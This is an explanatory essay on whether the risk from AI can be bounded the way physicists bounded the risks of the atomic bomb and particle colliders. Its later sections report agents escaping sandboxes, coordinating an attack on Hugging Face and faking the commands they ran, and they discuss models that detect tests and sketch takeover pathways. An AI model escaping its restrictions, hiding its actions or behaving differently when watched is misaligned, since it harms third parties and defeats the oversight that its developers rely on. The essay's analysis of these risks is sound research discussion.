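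The best case for relying on the record is that most people cannot check the physics. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and critic of the technology industry, makes a related argument in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on Idle Words. He argues that if visitors in strange robes told you a UFO was about to arrive, your experience of cults would be a good reason not to join them, even if you could not fault their argument.

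Rothman's list mixes very different things, though. The Maya prophecy had no mechanism behind it, while the Y2K bug was a real software fault that by his figure cost the United States $300 billion. Successful repairs would explain the quiet New Year as well as his conclusion that the scare had been a con or a serious mistake. A list of official reassurances would give a different impression. During the outbreak of mad cow disease, British ministers told the public that beef was safe, and people later died of the human form. Rothman's list also could never include a fear that had come true and killed everyone, because nobody would be left to add it.

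Four failures are also too few to show that the risk is low. If every such fear had an even chance of coming true, all four would still fail about one time in 16, so at the usual 95% confidence level Rothman's list does not rule out even a 50% risk. Ten failures would rule out only risks above about 26%. Ruling out risks above one in a million would take around three million false alarms, all of the same kind as the fear being assessed.

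Centuries of failed prophecies would make a longer list, but they are little evidence about a danger that physicists have found in their own equations. Judging the warnings by who gave them would not have helped either, since the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that the atmosphere could ignite, and Frank Wilczek, also a physicist, called strangelets a respectable possibility. If ignition and dangerous strangelets were impossible all along, their absence is evidence about nitrogen and quarks, but almost none about the next technology.

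A false alarm can still be reasonable, as a case from biology shows. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to halt some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case they created dangerous germs, and scientists complied. In 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume under strict guidelines, which regulators later relaxed as experience accumulated. The case would fit on Rothman's list, but nobody could have known that in 1974. Berg said in 2007 that the scientists had "overestimated the risks" but "had no data as a basis for deciding".

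### Dismissing a fear once it has a bound

Unlike the fears about Berg's experiments, the fears about the bomb and the colliders each involved a definite mechanism, governed by laws of nature that physicists already understood fairly well. Physicists could exaggerate the uncertain quantities and see whether any danger remained. This is a better reason to dismiss those fears than the failure of earlier prophecies.

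Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about AI, accepted this reasoning for colliders in *History is always for someone and for some purpose* (2008), which compared LA-602 with the 1999 panel's review. He did not fear accelerators and saw no need to worry about risks that people can calculate to be tiny when there were "incalculable large-looking existential risks" to worry about. A rule like this lets people stop arguing about a fear without judging the character of those who raised it.

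Dismissing a catastrophe works best when the safety margin is much larger than the errors experts are known to make. An error of a factor of two to four, like the one at Castle Bravo, would hardly have mattered to LA-602's estimate that igniting the atmosphere would take a bomb 100 million times the size of Trinity. It could have mattered a great deal to the safety factor of 1.6.

Checking a calculation may also miss its weakest part. The mathematician Richard Hamming recalled being asked at Los Alamos to check the arithmetic on whether a nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere. He found no mistake, but he pointed out that no experiment had measured the reactions at the energies concerned. The man who had asked him replied that he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics.

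The rule also does not apply when there is no bound on the risk. It then gives no reason to dismiss the danger, but the lack of a bound does not show that the danger is real.

### What would it cost to review every fear?

Bethe thought a good result for one bomb did not cover the next, and wrote that a detailed study of an improved design's particular features would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested it. Jason Matheny took a similar view of AI in missile warning systems and gene editing of dangerous germs when he directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In remarks the centre published, he called for careful assessments "beforehand rather than after the fact". He said that physicists had shown ignition to be impossible only after Trinity, and that by one account Enrico Fermi had put the chance as high as 10%. Bethe remembered the calculations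 being done before the test, and Fermi joking about a bet to relieve the tension, but Matheny's advice is sensible whichever account is right.

One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that scientists could not investigate "every crazy doomsday scenario suggested". Yudkowsky agreed that there must be a threshold, but thought both the bomb and RHIC had passed it, and stressed that he wanted analysis, not a ban. Another reader explained that strangelets qualified because a practising physicist had proposed them, accepted theory allowed them, and only a calculation could rule them out. By contrast, nothing we know about the world suggests how reciting nonsense syllables could accidentally cast a spell.

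This makes a workable filter, which rules out the Maya calendar but keeps burning nitrogen and strangelets for review. These reviews need not be expensive. The 1999 panel took less than three months, and much of the cost that Rothman complained about came from lawsuits, not calculations.

Yudkowsky was more worried about whether a review could be honest. He saw LA-602 as a real inquiry, written by scientists for scientists, and the RHIC review as public relations, because everyone knew beforehand what it was supposed to conclude. Robert Jaffe, a member of the 1999 panel, told a student in 2002 that no scientist who understood the physics had seen "the slightest threat". He added that Wilczek had been asked to join "to pay the wages of his sin" in bringing up strangelets. Yudkowsky argued that scientists who admit any doubt now endanger their funding, and that only a report kept secret from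 the public for fifty years could be fair.

His readers found problems with this. A secret report cannot help the public decide which risks to accept, and scientists who badly want a machine may be biased in private too. Bethe's article is also a counterexample, because he publicly admitted a weakness in his evidence, although his verdict was firmer than LA-602's. Yudkowsky also somewhat exaggerated the contrast by quoting LA-602 as leaving a "distinct possibility" of some other kind of burning, when the word in the scanned report appears to be "distant".

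### The bomb and the colliders in the AI debate

Few sceptics of AI risk seem to cite the colliders. Rothman did not mention AI. Cegłowski, who dismisses the fear of superintelligent machines, drew his comparison from the atomic bomb instead. He said the Los Alamos physicists could trust their predictions because the laws of nuclear reactions were "straightforward and fairly well understood", and he compared our understanding of the mind to alchemy. He likened people who worry about superintelligence to bomb scientists so absorbed by the risk of igniting the atmosphere that they forget they are making nuclear weapons. He wanted more attention to surveillance and to the people who control AI.

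Bethe had made much the same point in 1946, when he called nuclear war an "immeasurably greater danger" than ignition, but he had done the calculation first. If our understanding of the mind really is like alchemy, nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, so Cegłowski's comparison is a reason to attend to present harms but not to dismiss future ones. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended his talk again in June, repeating his claim that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". That claim was out of date by then, because researchers had been testing AI systems for deception and other misaligned behaviour for several years.

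Other writers use these cases to argue for taking AI risk seriously, or at least for asking how much of it is acceptable. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben starts from the LHC and asks how likely the destruction of humanity must be to outweigh a project's benefits. AI Impacts compares risk limits scientists have proposed with a 2022 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 to 10%. Even 5% is about 17,000 times Compton's reported limit. The survey figures show how worried many researchers were, but not how large the risk is. They are estimates, not bounds, and AI Impacts notes that the field has no agreed way to calculate them.

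The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström goes further in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), calling Trinity the one striking predecessor of what AI companies are doing now. He says the test went ahead despite LA-602's request for further work, and compares this with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI reported that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, but that "further research is needed". However, LA-602 came out a year after Trinity, so the test could not have gone ahead despite its request. The evidence also differed greatly, despite the similar wording, because the physicists had a calculation with an enormous margin and OpenAI had tests of a single model.

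Häggström's main argument does not depend on the comparison. He wants AI developers to show that the risk is small before they release a system. Like Calogero, he also warns that risks that are acceptable individually add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he might accept a 2% risk of extinction for the benefits of AI. If every new model carried that risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 models.

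The bomb came up again in 2026 on the online forum LessWrong. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, had commented on *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition by AI company employees. Zhao feared that competition with China would lead to reckless risks, and compared this to the Manhattan Project testing its bomb while thinking it might ignite the oxygen in the air. A critic replied that the worry concerned nitrogen, and that physicists had ruled it out before the test, so they had not gambled with the world. Given LA-602's own reservations, the critic went too far in putting the probability of ignition at zero. But the critic did not use the case to dismiss AI risk, and recommended LA-602's policy of exaggerating uncertain dangers. Zhao's fear about competition does not depend on the physicists having gambled. If Buck's account is right, Compton was prepared to stop the project during the war, and told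 her it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

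## Is there a natural record that limits the risk from AI?

Physicists could bound the risk from colliders because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years, whose results they could inspect. There has been no comparable natural trial of AI, but writers on both sides of the debate have suggested possible substitutes: the evolution of human intelligence, the history of firms and states, the absence of alien machines, and the use of AI systems so far.

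### Five conditions

The cosmic-ray argument is strong where the natural record meets five conditions, and the gaps critics found in the argument show why each condition matters.

1. The natural process must be the same as the artificial one. Cosmic rays might make only fast strangelets on the Moon, and this difference from a collider opened a loophole.
2. It must be at least as extreme. Some cosmic rays carry far more energy than the LHC's beams.
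3. Past trials must far outnumber planned ones. The Moon had seen too few of the collisions most like RHIC's, and the bound based on them came out at a useless 1.
4. Any harm must have been visible. A strangelet that consumed a star would have made it explode or glow.
5. Survival must not have selected the record. Observer selection affects the evidence of the Moon much less than the evidence about vacuum decay.

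A record that fails one of these conditions can still be evidence, but it cannot put a ceiling on the risk unless some further argument fills the gap. None of the four candidates for AI meets all five:

| Record | Same process | As extreme | Enough past trials | Harm visible | Not selected by survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Firms and states | No | No | No | Mostly | Partly |
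| No alien machines | Unknown | Possibly | Unknown | Partly | No |
| AI already in use | Partly | No | No | Partly | Mostly |

### The evolution of human intelligence

People who worry about AI often cite evolution as a warning. Natural selection favours traits that leave more copies of an animal's genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. Training might likewise reward an AI system for behaving well and leave it with different goals. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes one version of the argument, in which the problem starts only when the new minds become capable enough to find their own ways to get what they want, as humans did when they invented condoms.

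Jacob Cannell drew the opposite lesson in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Measured by the number of gene copies, human intelligence has been an enormous success, whatever people think they are pursuing. Cannell argued that if intelligent minds commonly defeated the goal that had shaped them, we should expect to find traces of clever species that suddenly died out, such as "ruins of proto pachyderm cities", but nobody has found any.

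This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks such failures are inevitable. It is a poor basis for a bound, because we would also see no ruins if no earlier species had become clever enough to build a city. The absence of ruins therefore adds no safe trials, which leaves humans as the only one. A single success does not rule out even a 95% chance of failure at the usual level of confidence. The human trial is also still running, and reliable contraception is only a few generations old.

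Cannell's evidence partly escapes observer selection, because an earlier species could have destroyed itself without preventing people from evolving later and digging up its cities. The bigger difficulty is that evolution may not resemble AI training. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* called evolution "a very bad reference class". A sharp left turn is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope attributed the leap in human abilities to the way evolution works. Selection shapes the brain's learning process, but each brain starts from scratch and takes billions of learning steps before it dies, while selection takes at most one in that time. Once culture let people build on what earlier generations had learned, progress was bound to speed up. Developers do not train AI in this way, so Pope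 saw no reason to expect the same leap.

Pope was answering pessimists, but if evolution is too unlike training to predict a disaster, it is also too unlike training to rule one out. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objected that so strict a standard would reject almost every argument by analogy. That objection is fair when someone only wants to show that something could happen, since a loose similarity may be enough. Setting a bound on the risk requires a much closer match. For example, the 1999 panel had to defend even its use of iron nuclei in place of gold.

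Evolution also offers some reassurance about how much power intelligence brings. Warnings about AI often start by claiming that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Grace argues that human power comes mainly from knowledge that people share and accumulate. A Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the oceans. An AI system slightly more intelligent than any one person might therefore gain little from its intelligence alone. But Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, in which case the danger would be about the same.

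### Firms and states

Grace's most interesting argument applies the usual reasoning about AI risk to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that society wants. They can do far more than any individual, and they accumulate money and influence. By that reasoning, they should have taken control of the future from humans, but people and other organisations mostly manage to contain the serious problems they cause.

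One obvious reply is that firms consist of people, and another is that they are not clever or consistent enough to be so dangerous. Grace answers that the argument about AI must then state these differences and rely on them. This demand is fair, and it rules out any version of the argument that would apply equally well to existing firms. It does not quantify the risk, and Grace still considers extinction from AI a reasonable concern.

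Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* describes how corporations differ from a superintelligence. A firm does far better than an individual on work that many people can share, which is why Boeing can design a better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. It does little better on work that one person has to do alone. In 2010, the best Go player at a company the size of Microsoft would probably not have beaten the world champion. A firm also can't think faster than its staff. Its directors can be prosecuted, and they would object to a plan that killed everyone, including them. Rival firms and governments of equal or greater strength also hold it in check.

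An advanced AI system might have none of these limits, so the record of corporations is not extreme enough to bound the risk. Treating it as a bound is a mistake that Arbital calls "precedented therefore harmless".

States are a harder test than corporations because they are more powerful. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that governments have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them many times. It also suggests that firms may look safe partly because governments would never let them keep such weapons. If so, the good behaviour of firms is evidence of how well stronger bodies can restrain them, and there might be nothing stronger than AI systems to restrain those. The reply concludes that it is unclear whether the record of governments supports or undermines the case for AI risk.

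States have had nuclear weapons for 81 years without fighting a global nuclear war, but that record sets only a weak limit on the risk of one. By the same arithmetic as for the woman on the footbridge, it rules out an annual risk above about 4%. If such a war would have killed everyone, observer selection also affects the count.

Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, makes this comparison most fully. He describes modern states and corporations as artificial agents with superhuman powers, which people have built for their own convenience since the seventeenth century. He thinks this has mostly worked, since life expectancy has more than doubled and people have become far richer. But he also holds these agents responsible for global wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage, and he thinks they could still kill everyone. An optimist can infer that humanity has already survived one handover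 of power, but many millions of people died in the process, so this record is less reassuring about AI than the Moon's survival under cosmic rays is about colliders.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls the law's record of dealing with systemic harm from corporations and governments "mixed". It warns that billions of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, could obey every existing law and still do damage, because rapid decisions that are harmless individually may be destructive together.

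### The absence of alien machines

Posner dismissed vacuum decay on the grounds that some older civilisation would already have caused it. A similar argument can be made about AI. If advanced AI systems usually escaped their makers and spread through space in search of energy and materials, some of them should have arrived by now, or at least be visible from here, because the galaxy has billions of stars older than the Sun. Astronomers have seen none, which suggests that such escapes are rare.

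If it worked as a record, the empty sky would be better than the others in one respect, because it could cover machines far more advanced than any on Earth. But nobody knows how many trials it contains. If a thousand other civilisations had built advanced AI and none had lost control in a way we could see, the risk of that outcome would probably be below three in a thousand for each civilisation. If there have been no others, we can learn nothing about AI from the empty sky. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term Great Filter for whatever prevents dead matter from giving rise to life that spreads visibly through space. The filter could lie at the origin of life, in which case there may have been no other civilisations to build AI.

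Machines that stayed under their makers' control might also spread through space. The fact that we see no machines doing so is evidence against expansion of any kind, so it does not show whether civilisations that build AI tend to keep control of it. We would not see an AI system that killed its makers and then stayed on its home planet. A pessimist can even take the lack of visible expansion as a sign that technological civilisations do not last.

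Observer selection severely weakens the evidence from an empty sky. Machines that spread at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after the first sign of them, as a bubble of new vacuum would. If they used up the planets they reached, people could exist only where the machines had not yet arrived, and would see an empty sky however common the machines were elsewhere.

### AI systems already in use

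The most relevant record is AI's own. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute), compares AI to electricity, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should control, and argues that this does not require drastic policies. If that is right, experience with AI should be a good guide to its dangers, as it is with other tools. By late 2026 people were using AI systems very widely, and no global catastrophe had followed.

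How much does a clean record rule out? Suppose that each use has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe and that the uses are independent. The chance of n safe uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) describes it as very accurate when n is large.

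If people had used AI systems a trillion times without a catastrophe, the ceiling on the risk would be 3 × 10⁻¹² per use. That is lower than the best lunar bound on a strangelet disaster at RHIC, but the RHIC bound covered the machine's whole planned life, while this one covers a single use. Over another trillion uses, a risk of 3 × 10⁻¹² per use would add up to a 95% chance of catastrophe, and the record could not rule that out.

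In general, the ceiling depends on how many future uses there will be for each past one:

| Future uses compared with past uses | Ceiling on the chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One thousandth as many | 0.3% |
| One tenth as many | 26% |
| The same number | 95% |
| Ten times as many | Almost 100% |

These figures don't depend on the total number of past uses. The LHC was in a much better position, since natural collisions on the Earth alone outnumbered the planned ones by a hundred thousand to one. For AI, future uses may well outnumber past ones. If use doubled every year, each year would bring more uses than all the previous years together, and the ceiling on the risk for the coming year would stay at about 95% however many years had passed without a catastrophe.

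This doesn't mean that the risk is anywhere near 95%, since the rule gives only an upper bound. Careless use of the rule can make even that bound too high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. For example, if ten kinds of AI system have each had 1,000 safe uses, the upper bound for each is 0.3% per use. Adding these up suggests an upper bound of 3% on the chance of a catastrophe when people use each kind once more, but the ten records taken together support a bound of 0.3%.

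A more serious problem is that future systems will differ from past ones. A system that is too weak to seize control will be safe every time it is used, whatever it would do if it were stronger. A trillion such uses are therefore little evidence that a much more capable successor would be safe, just as a thousand walks across a footbridge are little evidence that it could hold a lorry. The AI record differs most from the cosmic ray record in this respect, because many cosmic rays were more energetic than anything the physicists planned.

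The uses are not independent either. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so a situation that makes one copy misbehave may do the same to thousands of others. Copies can also act together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents got around the barriers between them during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the rule of three assumes independent trials, the 1,200 agents count as much closer to one trial than to 1,200.

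There have been other such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. The record of AI in use therefore contains no global catastrophe but many smaller failures.

There may be other incidents that nobody outside the companies knows about. The technology newsletter Platformer noted that OpenAI was not obliged to publish as much as it did about the attack. AI systems can also interfere with the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. The cases they saw looked like small tests, but Cotra could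 not rule out larger ones. The physicists who reviewed collider risks did not have this problem, because a strangelet could not alter an astronomer's count of supernovae.

### Do small failures count for or against a large one?

Some commentators thought the attack revealed little about AI systems turning against people. In Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026), chief executive Dan Shipper pointed out that the model had been trained to be unusually persistent, had no safeguards against hacking, and had been told to find an exploit, so it naturally used the weaknesses it found. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) classed the incident as a "normal accident", which is one that complicated, tightly connected systems will produce sooner or later without anyone intending it.

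Cotra found the attack far more alarming. Six months earlier, researchers had documented single agents cheating by altering tests or looking up answers. Measured from that starting point, the attack felt to Cotra "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The agents had cooperated on long projects, and some had risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Cotra expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and might gradually gain control of the company from there. The 50% is an impression of how far behaviour had moved, not a measurement, and it depends on progress continuing at the same speed.

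The collider fears offer a way to think about this disagreement. A positively charged strangelet would have met the first three of the 1999 panel's four conditions and would almost certainly have done no harm. But if RHIC had produced one, physicists would have had to take the danger much more seriously, because three things they had thought unlikely would have turned out to be true.

The attack on Hugging Face is similar. Loss of control would probably require agents to evade their restrictions, cooperate without permission, hide what they were doing and hold out against people trying to stop them. As an illustration, someone who gave each step a one in ten chance and treated the steps as independent would have put the chance of all four at one in 10,000. After seeing agents do the first two, that person should raise the estimate to one in 100, even though the world had come to no great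 harm. Shipper's explanation weakens this evidence for ordinary use, where safeguards are in place, but the evidence still matters because developers will keep building persistent systems and giving them dangerous tests.

Small failures can also make a large one less likely, if people learn from them. Air travel became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed the faults. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log their incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers, to find out what drove the agents to misbehave and how training produced those motives. Collider physicists could not have learned this way, because a single dangerous strangelet would have destroyed the Earth.

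This kind of learning requires later failures to remain visible. Cotra observed that the agents had been trying to fool an automated scorer and had made little effort to deceive human investigators, though they could easily have deceived them. Cotra was not sure there would be another warning as clear. If reports of such incidents became rare in 2027, investigators would need a way to tell whether agents were misbehaving less often or hiding it better.

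## Can theory or testing put a ceiling on the risk from AI?

Physicists dismissed the risk of black holes at RHIC by calculating how far a collision fell short of making one, without relying on any natural record. A bound on AI risk could therefore still come from theory or from tests of AI systems, even though AI has no such record.

### Limits on intelligence

Collisions at RHIC fell short of the conditions for forming a black hole by a factor of at least 10²², and Jaffe and colleagues called the relevant quantities "absurdly small". A comparable argument for AI would show that physics or mathematics keeps machines far below the ability needed to cause a catastrophe.

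Physics limits computers, but the limits seem to leave plenty of room above human ability. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁸ bits a second. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a five-millionth of the data centre's power. A catastrophe might need only slightly more than human ability, or many copies of a system at about human level. Nobody knows how much ability a catastrophe would take, so nobody can calculate how far short of it a machine falls.

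Practical obstacles may matter more. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) pointed out that a system can be better than humans without being "arbitrarily capable". To gain power, it might need computing hardware, trial and error in the real world, and factories too large to hide. It would also face people helped by other AI systems. These obstacles make a takeover harder, but nobody can convert them into a factor like 10²².

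Computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out, sets a stricter limit, which applies to the people checking an AI rather than to the AI itself. Suppose a program could decide whether any other program would ever harm people. For any program P, someone could build a new program that runs P in isolation and does something harmful if P finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so the checker cannot exist. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) concluded that there are mathematical limits on anyone's ability to guarantee that a superintelligent machine is harmless.

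This result rules out a checker that works for every possible program, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe, or design one that is easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues also noted that people run billions of programs, such as phone apps, without proof that they won't start a nuclear war, and are confident that they won't. They thought it was not obvious that the same confidence would be justified for superintelligence.

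### A chain of six premises

A strangelet disaster would have required four conditions to hold. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a similar chain of premises for an AI disaster. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. He estimated the probability of each premise by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

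| Premise | Probability | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | Forecasts of AI progress and expert opinion |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning and awareness seem useful for many tasks |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Developers select systems by their behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding their goals |
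| Some systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Competition, and poor prospects for international coordination |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | Doubt that people would recover after failures on that scale |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | A view he had not thought about "very much" |

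Multiplying these figures gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them is valid even if the premises aren't independent. But people find it hard to fully imagine that an earlier premise has come true, so they may treat the premises as less connected than they are. Carlsmith also warned that adding premises tends to lower the result. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

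The steps of the strangelet story are connected too. Kent divided it into five and noted that if the first three were true, the other two would also be plausible. But some of the panel's conditions were hard to meet together, whereas Carlsmith's premises tend to reinforce each other. A system that can fool its developers is more likely to be deployed and to win a struggle afterwards. The same commercial pressure that pushes a company to release a doubtful system also pushes it to keep the system running.

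The support for the numbers differs even more. The panel knew of "no plausible suggestion" for why a collision should produce a strangelet, or why one should have a negative charge. Its estimate of 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision came from a model that used accelerator data. Carlsmith's figures are all judgements, and none is below 40%. Six premises would each need a probability of about 0.3% to give a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the yearly limit Kent derived for colliders.

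The chain would not give a ceiling even if every figure were right, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. Carlsmith called his result a lower bound for this reason. The first two premises also look far more likely than they did in 2021, because companies have since built and sold AI agents that make and carry out plans. Treating both as certain and keeping the other figures raises the result to about 10%.

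In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates also multiplied conditional probabilities and got about 1.6%, but argued that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. For example, if the risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in 10,000, the average is about 5%, although the risk may well be tiny. Bates thought it more likely than not that the risk was below 3%. That helps describe the uncertainty, but expected deaths depend on the average, which depends mostly on the worst cases.

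### A theorem about a disinterested predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that does have the form of a risk bound. It concerns a proposed AI system that would only estimate how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed body of data. Developers would never reward the system for the effects of its answers, so its training would give it no reason to prefer one outcome to another. A guardrail written in ordinary code would use the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and would withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

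A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the odds of that harm by more than a limit that people have chosen. The theorem states that, at every stage of training,

chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose we sort all the predictors that training might start from into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the highest proportion of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase the dangerous proportion in any band. After training, no band can have a dangerous proportion above C × R, so the proportion across all the bands can't exceed it either. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the ceiling would be one in a billion.

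The difficult part is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many mistaken safety judgements that all served the same goal. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users through 100 risky exchanges with each. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 exchanges. If one predictor in a hundred would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the proportion that would make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

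They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single fault caused all 10,000 mistakes, the proportion could be as high as one in a hundred. They expect errors that affect many answers to put a predictor in a different band. But R comes from the worst band, so the bound would still have to allow for such predictors. They argue that C is small because training never rewards harmful results and could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C without proving that the limit is low.

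Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. Tests could refute a low value of R by finding many dangerous predictors, but could not confirm it. By contrast, the panel had measurements for its lunar bound on strangelets: the iron in the Moon's soil and the cosmic rays that strike it.

The theorem also doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile questions, or agents that use the predictor as a component. The wider safety argument assumes that an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would stay safe over a long series of answers, although each answer might add a little risk. Bengio and colleagues specify what the system would have to do but don't give a complete way to build it. The theorem doesn't apply to AI systems that are rewarded for achieving results, as many current agents are, so it puts no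 ceiling on the risk from the systems people now use.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included it in their AI safety policies.

Some AI safety cases rest on inability, the claim that a model could not do serious harm even if it tried. This is the closest parallel to the black-hole argument, because it doesn't depend on the model's goals. According to Axios' September 2026 article *Here's how AI could kill us all*, that year's International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

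If that judgement is right, it is a good reason not to expect a catastrophe from current systems, but it has to be made again as models improve. A few new models might close the gap in ability, whereas no upgrade of RHIC could have made up a shortfall of 10²². The gap is also hard to measure, because a model that fails a test may have abilities that the testers did not bring out.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases from the viewpoint of safety engineering. It cites a published inability case for cyberattacks in which the claim of "no risk" rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. More broadly, it objects that AI developers test a finished system, find nothing wrong and call it safe. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but they argue mainly from the careful decisions they made throughout the design.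 The paper argues that AI safety cases should cover a system's whole life, from before its training until its retirement. Otherwise, it warns, the result could be "paper safety", a document that only rubber-stamps a decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made much the same criticism of the 1999 RHIC review.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that writing a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk from the start of development. Their approach would probably catch more problems, but it would not bound the risk. Aircraft engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how training shapes a model's goals.

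### When a model recognises a test

If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, then by the rule of three its rate of misbehaviour is probably below three in 10,000, as long as the tests resemble real use. They don't if the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves better when it detects a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists awareness of being tested among the preconditions in its version of Carlsmith's argument. Bengio and colleagues cite several later studies in which models recognised evaluations and adjusted their behaviour.

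A model that misbehaves only outside tests could pass any number of them. The lunar evidence had a similar loophole for strangelets that form only at rest. But it would have been a coincidence if strangelets had exactly the property that hid the danger, whereas a model's training may push it towards hiding its misbehaviour. In Carlsmith's example, developers penalise a model for lying but teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. He expected visible warnings to become rarer as models grew more capable, whether or not the models had become safer.

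A failed test is still informative when the model can detect that its developers may be watching. If it deceives them even then, they have good reason to worry about how it will behave when they are not watching. Test awareness therefore weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones, so testing is better at revealing a danger than at putting a ceiling on it.

### The "Compton constant" and other estimates

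If no bound is available, one can try to estimate the risk directly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that superintelligent AI escapes human control. The name refers to Arthur Compton's reported limit on the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The paper gave that limit as three in 100,000, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's article.

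The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the four researchers, said he had estimated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). The estimate assumes that somebody builds such a system, so it is not a forecast that a catastrophe will happen.

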